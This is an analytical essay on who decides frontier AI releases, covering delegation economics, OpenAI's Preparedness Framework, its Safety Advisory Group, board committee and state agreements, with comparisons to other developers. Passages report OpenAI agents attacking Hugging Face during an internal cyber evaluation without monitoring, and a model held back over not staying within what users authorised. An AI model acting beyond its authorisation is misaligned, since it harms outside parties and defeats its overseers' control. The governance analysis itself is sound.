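A company can widen access by degrees, but the release itself is often a yes-or-no decision. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, analyse such decisions and reach a different conclusion from Dessein's. If the superior has no information of her own, asking the agent for advice gives the same result as delegating the decision to him, provided she would act on the advice. When he is too biased for that, asking is better because she can ignore him. The argument for giving up formal authority is therefore much stronger for choices of degree, such as how widely to open access, than for the release decision.

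In the previous section's example, 80% of proposed models are safe, and an unsafe release loses L units for every unit a safe one gains. If L is 5, an executive who has no other information should refuse, because the average result of a release is 0.8 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.2. The product owner has imperfect evidence about safety and values a safe launch twice as much as she does. Under the assumptions about evidence that Garfagnini and colleagues often use, he recommends releasing 85% of safe models and 38% of unsafe ones. She should still follow his advice, which gives her an average of 0.30 per proposal, compared with 0.36 if she could see his evidence herself. She should stop following it only if he values a safe launch more than ten times as much as she does. If L is 20, the limit is two and a half times.

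Garfagnini and colleagues consider only an agent who leans towards acceptance, but their equations also work for a safety team that leans towards refusal. If the executive would refuse a release without advice, she will follow the team's objections however cautious the team is. If L is only 2, she would release the model without advice, and the team can change her mind only if it values a safe launch more than a quarter as much as she does. In both cases, the party arguing against the default has to be credible. Announcing a launch date before testing ends makes release the default, so the safety team has to be credible instead of the product owner.

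Garfagnini and colleagues find that an executive who has evidence of her own also does better by asking the agent for advice than by looking at her evidence and then handing over the decision. Requiring both parties to vote yes is worse than either. The agent can then be less careful, like the lenient reviewers in series in the previous section. A product owner already leans towards release, and this makes him lean further. A safety team would probably become more lenient too, but that could bring it closer to the executive's view if it was stricter than her to begin with.

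Another option for some decisions is what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent acts without prior approval, and the superior can reverse his decision. Because reversal has drawbacks, she does so only when a lot is at stake. A product owner could ship small updates to an API this way, and a safety team could pause a service until the executive chose to restart it. The arrangement gives no protection once a company has published a model's weights.

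### How well the results carry over to dangerous models

Under squared losses, access that is too wide is as bad as access that is too narrow by the same amount. For a frontier model, too little access may reduce revenue and delay useful work, while too much could help someone carry out an attack that kills many people. If errors on the wide side are ten times as bad for the executive as errors of the same size on the narrow side, the best cap for a product owner with a bias of 0.1 falls from 0.9 to about 0.68. The best floor for a safety team with an equal and opposite bias falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, which leaves it almost free to choose. If wide errors are 81 times as bad, the product owner should have no discretion. Two parties with equal and opposite biases should therefore not have equal powers. An executive who counts only the company's losses will also set the cap too high for everyone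 else.

Cheap talk models also understate what an executive can learn when she can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that another line of theory assumes people can withhold information but can't lie about it. An executive who knows that a test took place can then treat a missing result as bad news, which gives the product owner a reason to show her any result better than the worst. When the safety team reports to her, she should worry more that it has left out good news, such as a safeguard that held up. But only some of the evidence is verifiable. A tester can demonstrate a prompt that makes a model write working attack code, but nobody can demonstrate in the same way that no such prompt exists, so the executive still has to judge how hard the testers looked.

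An executive may not know how biased her advisers are. Garfagnini and colleagues cite earlier work by Ottaviani showing that, even for choices that vary by degrees, asking an agent for advice can be better than delegating the decision to him when the superior is unsure of his bias. Executives can probably guess the direction of a product owner's bias from his sales targets, but it is harder to tell whether a safety lead who objects to a launch is unusually cautious or has seen something alarming.

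Finally, the adviser's career may depend on the person he advises. Aghion and Tirole treat α and β as fixed, but note that a superior can bring subordinates' interests closer to hers through recruitment, training and career design. In their model, close agreement makes an agent safer to trust with decisions. But a safety lead whose bonus and promotion depend on the chief executive may come to agree with her about launches without learning anything new about the models, which would make people outside the company no safer. The company's records might not reveal this. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring subordinates' real authority partly by how often their superiors overrule them, but warn that this measure misses proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. If a chief executive has never overruled her safety team, she may always have accepted its objections, or the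 team may have stopped raising the ones she would reject.

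## How safety recommendations reach the executive who decides

At a large AI developer, a safety concern passes through several people before it reaches the chief executive, unlike in the economists' models, where one adviser reports to one boss. Any of these people can soften the concern or send it back for more tests. OpenAI has published rules for each step.

### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks capabilities that could lead to such harm in three areas, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). Each area has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for models that create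 a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can run a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help.

The first of two documents, the Capabilities Report, describes where a model stands against these thresholds. Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model. OpenAI has decided beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. Because attackers would try to get around refusals, the testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do. The report contains the scores and any observations that affect how to interpret them.

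The second document, the Safeguards Report, describes what OpenAI plans to do about a dangerous capability. It lists the ways the proposed release could cause severe harm and matches each one to safeguards. It also covers how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and where the information is weak. For a model with High cyber capability, staff might argue that attackers can't get past its refusals, that monitoring would catch them before they did too much damage, or that only trustworthy customers will have access. Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it has to reach. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because the ones it built for earlier models will often be enough.

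OpenAI does not name the people who write either report. The writers could affect the outcome as much as the reviewers do, since they decide which caveats to include and how prominently to present them. A product manager and a tester could describe the same three failures in twenty attempts quite differently.

### What the Safety Advisory Group can find

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a review body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI wants the group to have diverse perspectives but reserves no seats for safety staff.

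After reading the Capabilities Report, the group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores were low enough, it can conclude that the model hasn't crossed one and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might mean having experts attack the model, running laboratory studies or bringing in outside evaluators. The group considers other evidence alongside the scores, such as how sound the tests were.

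The group then judges whether the safeguards are good enough for the proposed release. OpenAI lists three possible findings:

- The group is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and it recommends release.
- The group wants further evaluation of how well the safeguards work.
- The safeguards are insufficient, and the group recommends different release conditions or better safeguards.

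The list does not include a recommendation to abandon the release. If the group thought no available safeguard would be enough, it could still report that the present ones were insufficient, but OpenAI expects it to suggest a way forward. OpenAI also expects the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. An unfavourable finding will therefore probably reach the chief executive as a set of tasks to finish before launch.

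It is also unclear how sure the group has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says the 2025 text is clearer than the earlier version about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not addressing the level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The framework calls for a measure and a required level for each safeguard but gives no figures. Two groups of reviewers could therefore agree that a filter stops 95% of attacks and still reach different findings without either breaking a rule.

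When the group assesses a release, it also considers the existing risk from other companies' models. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI does not say who would make this judgment, so it presumably goes through the same chain as any other decision.

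### The chief executive's decision

The group's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the go/no-go decision, can reject the recommendation and accepts any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't hold up a decision by failing to report.

Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. OpenAI presents this as a way to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, but it also lets a chief executive replace a member they find obstructive at the end of the year without dismissing anyone. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so if the members disagree, the chair's view can become the group's recommendation. The framework does not require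 the chair to pass on the dissent.

The group can only advise on the release itself, but it has some control over what OpenAI examines and how thoroughly. It makes the final decision on whether the framework applies to a model when this is unclear. It also approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and can ask for deep dives or independent expert opinions.

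In the invented case from the first section, a tester gets working attack code out of the model two days before launch. If the model is already at High, OpenAI's rules call for a review of whether its safeguards are sufficient, since there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. If the risk is developing rapidly, the group can handle the report urgently while its chair coordinates an immediate reaction with leadership. A delegate can decide if the chief executive is travelling. But if the model is below High, because its attacks could cost victims millions of dollars rather than hundreds of billions, the framework doesn't require these safeguards. The decision then depends on OpenAI's other safety measures for lesser harms.

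OpenAI keeps a record of the reports, the group's decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations of the framework. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this, for example to protect intellectual property. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation or to disclose whether the chief executive followed it, so an employee who asked could learn of an override that the public might not.

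### What OpenAI changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published the first version of these rules, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023. According to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, it set up the Safety Advisory Group and a Preparedness team, and limited the release or further development of models according to their level of risk. A passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* assigns the Preparedness team to examine the limits of frontier models, run evaluations and synthesise reports. The 2025 text does not specify who writes up the evidence, but it makes the Safety Advisory Group share responsibility for the framework with the leader of OpenAI's safety organisation.

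In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates models, governs decisions and discloses results. The two reports were new, and OpenAI acknowledged that they were similar to documents Anthropic already used. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which had played no part in how it ran the framework. It also stopped judging safeguards by repeating the capability tests on a safeguarded model, an approach it now called flawed. A good score on the repeated tests proves little, because a model that refuses every question in a test may still answer the same questions when an attacker rewords them.

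The revision also removed persuasion from the framework, because OpenAI did not think its risks fitted the new definition of severe harm. OpenAI now handles political manipulation mainly through its rules for model behaviour, its usage policies and its investigations of misuse. Narrowing the list of tracked dangers reduced the Safety Advisory Group's influence without changing its powers, since a model that was unusually good at changing voters' minds would not need a report to the group for that reason alone.

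### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) announced that the earlier framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to an appendix of the earlier one for details of how the company governs deployment. That appendix gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate.

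The new document covers much less severe harm than before, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. However, its upper two tiers for cyberattacks, and for biological and chemical weapons, describe almost the same capabilities as the High and Critical thresholds. Staff who apply the tiers may therefore classify models much as they did before, despite the wider definition of harm. The document also restores manipulation as a risk category, but OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

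OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. This is worded as a firm rule, but the document doesn't put a number on "acceptable", so whoever decides what is acceptable also decides whether the rule applies. OpenAI has some protection against optimism because it allows for safety margins and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

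The requirement to explain in writing why a risk is acceptable is more useful. The justification must include reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold, and it draws on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and, where available, outside experts. In the invented case, the justification for the trial with forty customers might have depended on the model's refusals holding up against skilled attackers. The tester's discovery would then have undermined the stated reason for the approval, and the safety team would not have had to persuade anyone to reopen the decision.

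The two frameworks also differ in how OpenAI can change them. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the general counsel and several other senior people may propose updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The legal department runs the process, and OpenAI publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. For the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation to leadership, which decides, as it does for a release. Whoever decides on releases can therefore also change the rules meant to restrain that decision, subject to the board's oversight.

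### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that day, it pointed to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had come to think the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

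Before the rewrite, OpenAI began requiring a new form of monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its more capable models. The monitoring examines every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing needed. Constantin reports that no such monitoring was running on the model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

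Unlike a recommendation, these requirements are binding. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that, according to Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, teams can't go ahead with a training run until it meets the requirements, however long that takes. A research team whose run lacks monitoring has to wait even if nobody objects to that run. The effect is close to a veto, though OpenAI's leaders still write the requirements and presumably judge whether a run meets them.

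OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its *Preparedness Framework* by mid-November 2026. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that another version was in preparation. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. *Safety*, the list of safety posts in OpenAI's newsroom, shows no new version between 7 October and 9 November.

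The delay matters because the 2025 text sets no standard for safeguards at the Critical level and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified one. OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Without the update, it had to work out the requirements for Astra in posts and internal rules outside the published framework. Someone trying to check whether the chief executive had followed the procedure would have to piece it together from several documents.

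The latest of these is *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, deployment inside the company and deployment outside it. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the board oversees them. Reviewing models before internal use improves on a process built mainly around launches, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from inside OpenAI. But "may review" is weaker than the 2025 text, which makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment that the framework covers. The rewritten framework should show whether this is loose wording in a summary or OpenAI is moving routine decisions down to staff below the group.

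### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient for deployment. If both have to agree, the officer has something close to a veto, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of the companies' policies, high-risk cases also went to Anthropic's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors.

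Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that version 3 dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the old pledge, a decision-maker mainly had to judge whether the safeguards worked, but now someone also has to judge how far ahead the company is. Safety testers have no special knowledge of that, so the change probably gives executives more influence over a pause and testers less.

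Under Google DeepMind's 2025 rules, the company draws up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes the rules as saying that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review and approve the plan. The examples given are the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. A council that must approve a plan has more power than one that only advises on it. However, the wording allows the company to use one council, several, or presumably a different body. If executives can choose which council hears a case, they can choose the one most likely to agree with them. Approving a response plan is also a narrower power than approving a release, unless the plan says the release must wait.

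Microsoft's rules, which the first section described, are closer to OpenAI's, with executive officers or their delegates deciding on a recommendation.

| Developer and text | Who decides | What they decide | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Chief executive or a delegate | Whether to release, and whether to accept the residual risk | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; the board may reverse the decision |
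| Anthropic, 2025 (since replaced) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether safeguards are sufficient for deployment | High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | One or more internal councils | Whether to approve the response plan after an alert | Staff who draw up the plan |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Whether to release | Authors of a written recommendation |

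### The case for a single accountable executive

One argument for letting a single executive decide is speed. OpenAI's rule against a "filibuster" addresses a real problem, because a review body that could hold a report indefinitely could block a launch without explaining why. That is a reason not to require the body's approval, but a veto need not cause the same delay. A company could give its safety team five working days to object, then proceed if the team does not object. An executive with sole authority can also stop work quickly if she chooses to.

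A better argument for having one executive decide is that responsibility is clear. When one person signs for the residual risk, nobody can claim afterwards that the committee decided. If the safety team has a veto, an executive may treat its silence as proof that a model is safe and stop asking questions herself. She would then behave like the lenient reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model, who review one after another. A company can avoid this by making one person responsible for the launch and another for the decision not to object. Responsibility at OpenAI is less clear than it could be, because the chief executive may designate someone else to decide and the framework does not require the company to publish who decided.

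An executive also knows more about the harm a refusal would do. Holding back a cyber model may delay tools that defenders need, and a safety team that hears mainly about attacks could underestimate that harm. The team's incentives may also make it too cautious. In the earlier examples, releasing a safe model gains 1 unit and releasing an unsafe one loses 2, so a release is worthwhile on average if the chance that the model is unsafe is below one in three. A safety lead who got a tenth of the credit for a good launch and all the blame for a bad one would refuse once that chance passed about one in twenty. If she had a binding veto, she would block many models that nearly everyone would want released.

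Executives sometimes choose to slow down, as OpenAI's did in August 2026. The company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning for models it was preparing to deploy and held back the largest training run it had planned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety work. But these decisions came after a public attack on another company and a petition, signed by more than 1,000 technology workers, calling for the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. They are weaker evidence of how an executive would respond to a warning known only inside the company.

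### The case for a safety veto

The main argument for a veto is that the executive who knows the costs also has an interest in avoiding them. In the second section's example, the second reviewer objected to 104 models, of which 72 were safe and 32 unsafe. Overriding all the objections is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model loses less than 2.25 times what releasing a safe one gains. Suppose releasing a safe model gains one unit, and each missed launch date costs the company another unit, whether or not the model is safe. The executive would then override the objections whenever the loss from releasing an unsafe model was below 5.5 units. If that loss was 4 units, she would release all 104 models, and the harm from the 32 unsafe ones would exceed the benefit from the 72 safe ones by 56 units.

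Whether the executive would be wrong depends on what is lost by missing the date. If customers go without something useful while they wait, everyone should count part of the loss. If the company only loses sales to a competitor with an equally good model, the public loses very little. She can't easily separate these two losses, and her pay and investors give her reasons to count both in full.

Pressure from competitors makes this worse. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on OpenAI's later proposals for safety standards, says the company acknowledged that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The report also says that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision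 was unrelated to any safety incident. So companies do sometimes accept delays, but each has to accept the disadvantage without knowing whether its competitors will also delay.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want to reduce this pressure through shared standards. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. If every developer had to wait at the same points, a chief executive would lose less by listening to her safety team, and the team would need a veto less. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the standards. It would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code that outsiders can't verify, and that the company's chief scientist accepts that the values are hard to compare between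 laboratories. A company could therefore influence when it had to demonstrate safeguards.

A veto also has limits. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was running internally, so a power to block public releases would not have prevented it. A power to block internal tests might not have prevented it either, because OpenAI had underestimated the model and its safety staff might have done the same. Whoever holds a veto must learn of a danger in time to use it, which depends on the monitoring and reports described above.

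Formal models also give little support for a veto. Garfagnini and colleagues find that requiring both the executive and her adviser to approve a project gives worse results than letting her decide after hearing his advice. But they measure results by what the executive wants. If she counts only the company's losses and the public bears most of the harm, an outcome that is worse for her may be better for everyone else. The case for a veto therefore depends on how far her interests differ from the public's, and it can hold even if the safety team's judgment is no better than hers.

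A safety lead's veto is easier to justify if it covers only releases that miss a required safeguard level. A veto over any launch the safety team dislikes would be hard to defend, because the team's incentives may make it too cautious. Staff already set these levels under OpenAI's framework. The safety lead could block a release that misses one until the safeguard passes a new test or the board overrules the block in writing. The chief executive would decide every other case, including how to weigh risks that the tests can't measure. The chief executive could still push for low levels, but would have to do so before knowing which launch they would delay.

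## What boards of directors can review, delay or reverse

A board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, so it has the formal authority to stop any release she approves. To use that authority, directors have to hear about the release, understand the danger and act before launch. OpenAI has changed its arrangements for board oversight of releases several times since its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

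### How a release reaches the board

A company might have a rule that refers every major launch to the directors, or only launches where the chief executive has rejected a safety recommendation. Without such a rule, directors have to ask about a launch, and they usually do so only if they already suspect a problem. If the rule covers major launches, someone, probably a manager, still has to decide which launches are major.

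A launch must wait for the directors if they hold an approval right, but if they hold only a power to delay, it goes ahead unless they object. If the company sends them the papers on Thursday for a Monday launch, they have very little time to use that power.

In the invented case, where a tester gets the model to produce attack code two days before launch, directors who hadn't yet approved the release could wait for more tests. But if they had approved it two weeks earlier, after reading that the model consistently refused such requests, they would have no reason to reconsider unless someone told them about the attack code. The board's right to approve a release protects against late discoveries only if its approval lapses when the evidence behind it changes.

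A board can also reverse a decision the chief executive has already made. Before launch, this works like a veto. Published weights can't be recalled, so a board that wants any control over an open-weight release needs to review it beforehand.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him then left the board.

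The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, and no higher body overruled them. But they could not run OpenAI without its staff, so the employees and Microsoft had more real authority over who led it. The directors lost real authority because employees could leave, whereas the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model loses it because her subordinate knows more than she does.

Those involved have given different explanations for Altman's dismissal. Several testified in 2026 in the jury trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who was on the board when it dismissed Altman, said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, said Altman had undermined her and not always told the truth. Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy, but OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes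 the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that he also said he was sure there had been times when he did not tell the truth.

Others emphasize safety more. Courthouse News reports that former directors said they had raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes. One of them, the AI safety researcher Helen Toner, called the nonprofit's mission "deeply related" to safety. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI's directors hired to investigate, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety.

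These explanations are partly compatible. A board that relies on its chief executive for information about safety can't supervise safety once it stops believing him, even if it has no complaint about a particular model. It is also unclear why so many employees sided with Altman. They may have trusted him more than they trusted the directors, who gave them little explanation, but many also held shares that would have lost value if the company had broken up.

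Dismissal is a poor tool for controlling releases because it puts the whole company at risk over what may be a disagreement about one model. Employees and investors would find a one-month delay to that model much easier to accept, so the board's decision would be more likely to stand.

### The Safety and Security Committee

In December 2023, OpenAI published guidelines under which its board could hold back a model even if the company's leadership had judged it safe, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* also lets the board reverse leadership's decision.

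In May 2024 OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. OpenAI (2024) named four members: Bret Taylor, who chaired both the board and the committee, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both worked on safety at OpenAI, had left earlier that month, and Leike had accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) noted that these criticisms could bring scrutiny of Altman's place on the committee. As a member, he would have helped review processes he was responsible for as chief executive.

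Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024) that Altman left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined the committee in June. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether the concerns had been addressed.

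The committee had already reviewed the criteria OpenAI used to judge its o1 model fit for launch, and the results of o1's safety tests. OpenAI also planned a single safety and security framework with defined success criteria for launches, which the committee would approve. Approving the criteria could matter more than reviewing each launch, because four part-time directors can set a standard once and leave staff to apply it. The committee would also receive reports on models after their release, which it would need before it could sensibly recommend withdrawing one.

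### What California and Delaware required

Altman's dismissal and return also started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The company is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation owns about 26% of it, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that lets the Foundation's board appoint and remove the company's directors.

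The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before agreeing not to object. In a memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) required the committee to remain part of the nonprofit. The nonprofit and the company would also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI's own rules would stop it. In the invented case, it could require extra safeguards even if the model fell below OpenAI's High threshold.

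The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same powers. Both states also set conditions for the people who use those powers. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all board and board committee meetings, and he receives the information directors regularly get. When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. This should make them less likely to protect shareholders at the public's expense, but only if they can disregard the company's value.

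OpenAI must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes over the memorandum. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit makes the threat of enforcement more credible, whether or not it relies on the memorandum.

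Accounts of the committee's power have varied:

| Date | Who described the power | What the committee can do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Make recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | Oversee launches with the full board and delay them |
| October 2025 | California and Delaware | Require safeguards and halt releases; California adds an effective approval right |
| November 2025 | Kolter | "Request delays" until the company meets certain conditions |

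Kolter told the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien that the committee could request a delay (*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025). Taken literally, that is only a power to advise. But Kolter may simply have been polite, since he also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and a company has good reason to grant a request from a body that could order the delay instead.

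It is harder to tell whether the committee has an approval right or a power to halt. The memorandum does not say how long the committee has to respond or what happens if it doesn't. The contract might, but OpenAI has not published it or the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority. *Not For Private Gain*, a coalition of advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, points out in its 2026 update that OpenAI has not publicly explained which actions count as safety and security matters either. A product team's decision to make a chatbot warmer might count, given what Kolter told O'Brien about the committee's interest in users' mental health.

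### How the committee has used its power

Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. But Not For Private Gain quotes sworn testimony from May 2026 in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back.

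The two requested delays are good evidence that the committee has some influence in practice. When the states approved the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. However, Kolter did not say which models the delays concerned, how long they lasted or what the committee wanted changed, so they could have been two days for a missing test or two months for a serious danger.

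His account also suggests that, in practice, the company waits for the committee before launching a model. If the committee delays a release by requesting more data before a final review, the company must be treating that review as required. The Safety Advisory Group can't delay a decision that way.

Outsiders can't tell from a delay alone whether the committee influenced it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. Neither account mentions the committee. Management may have decided alone or expected the committee to refuse.

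The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test because it began inside OpenAI and involved no launch. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it could have asked about the evaluations that led to the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The attack happened the following weekend, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

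OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If the responders didn't think the activity was serious enough to stop, they may not have thought it worth reporting to directors. After the attack, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing OpenAI's review of the incident. The committee was well placed to demand answers from management, but less able to judge whether it should have asked sooner.

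### Who sits on the boards

The states put the committee in the nonprofit so that it would answer to the mission and not to investors, but in early September 2026 all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counts six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, the only one of the six who stayed on the committee when Kolter became chair in September 2024, runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer. He also voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and was the only director who did so and kept his seat, so a commercial tie does not determine how a director will vote.

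On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed as a director Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been working at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment met the states' requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the eleven directors still have duties to both boards.

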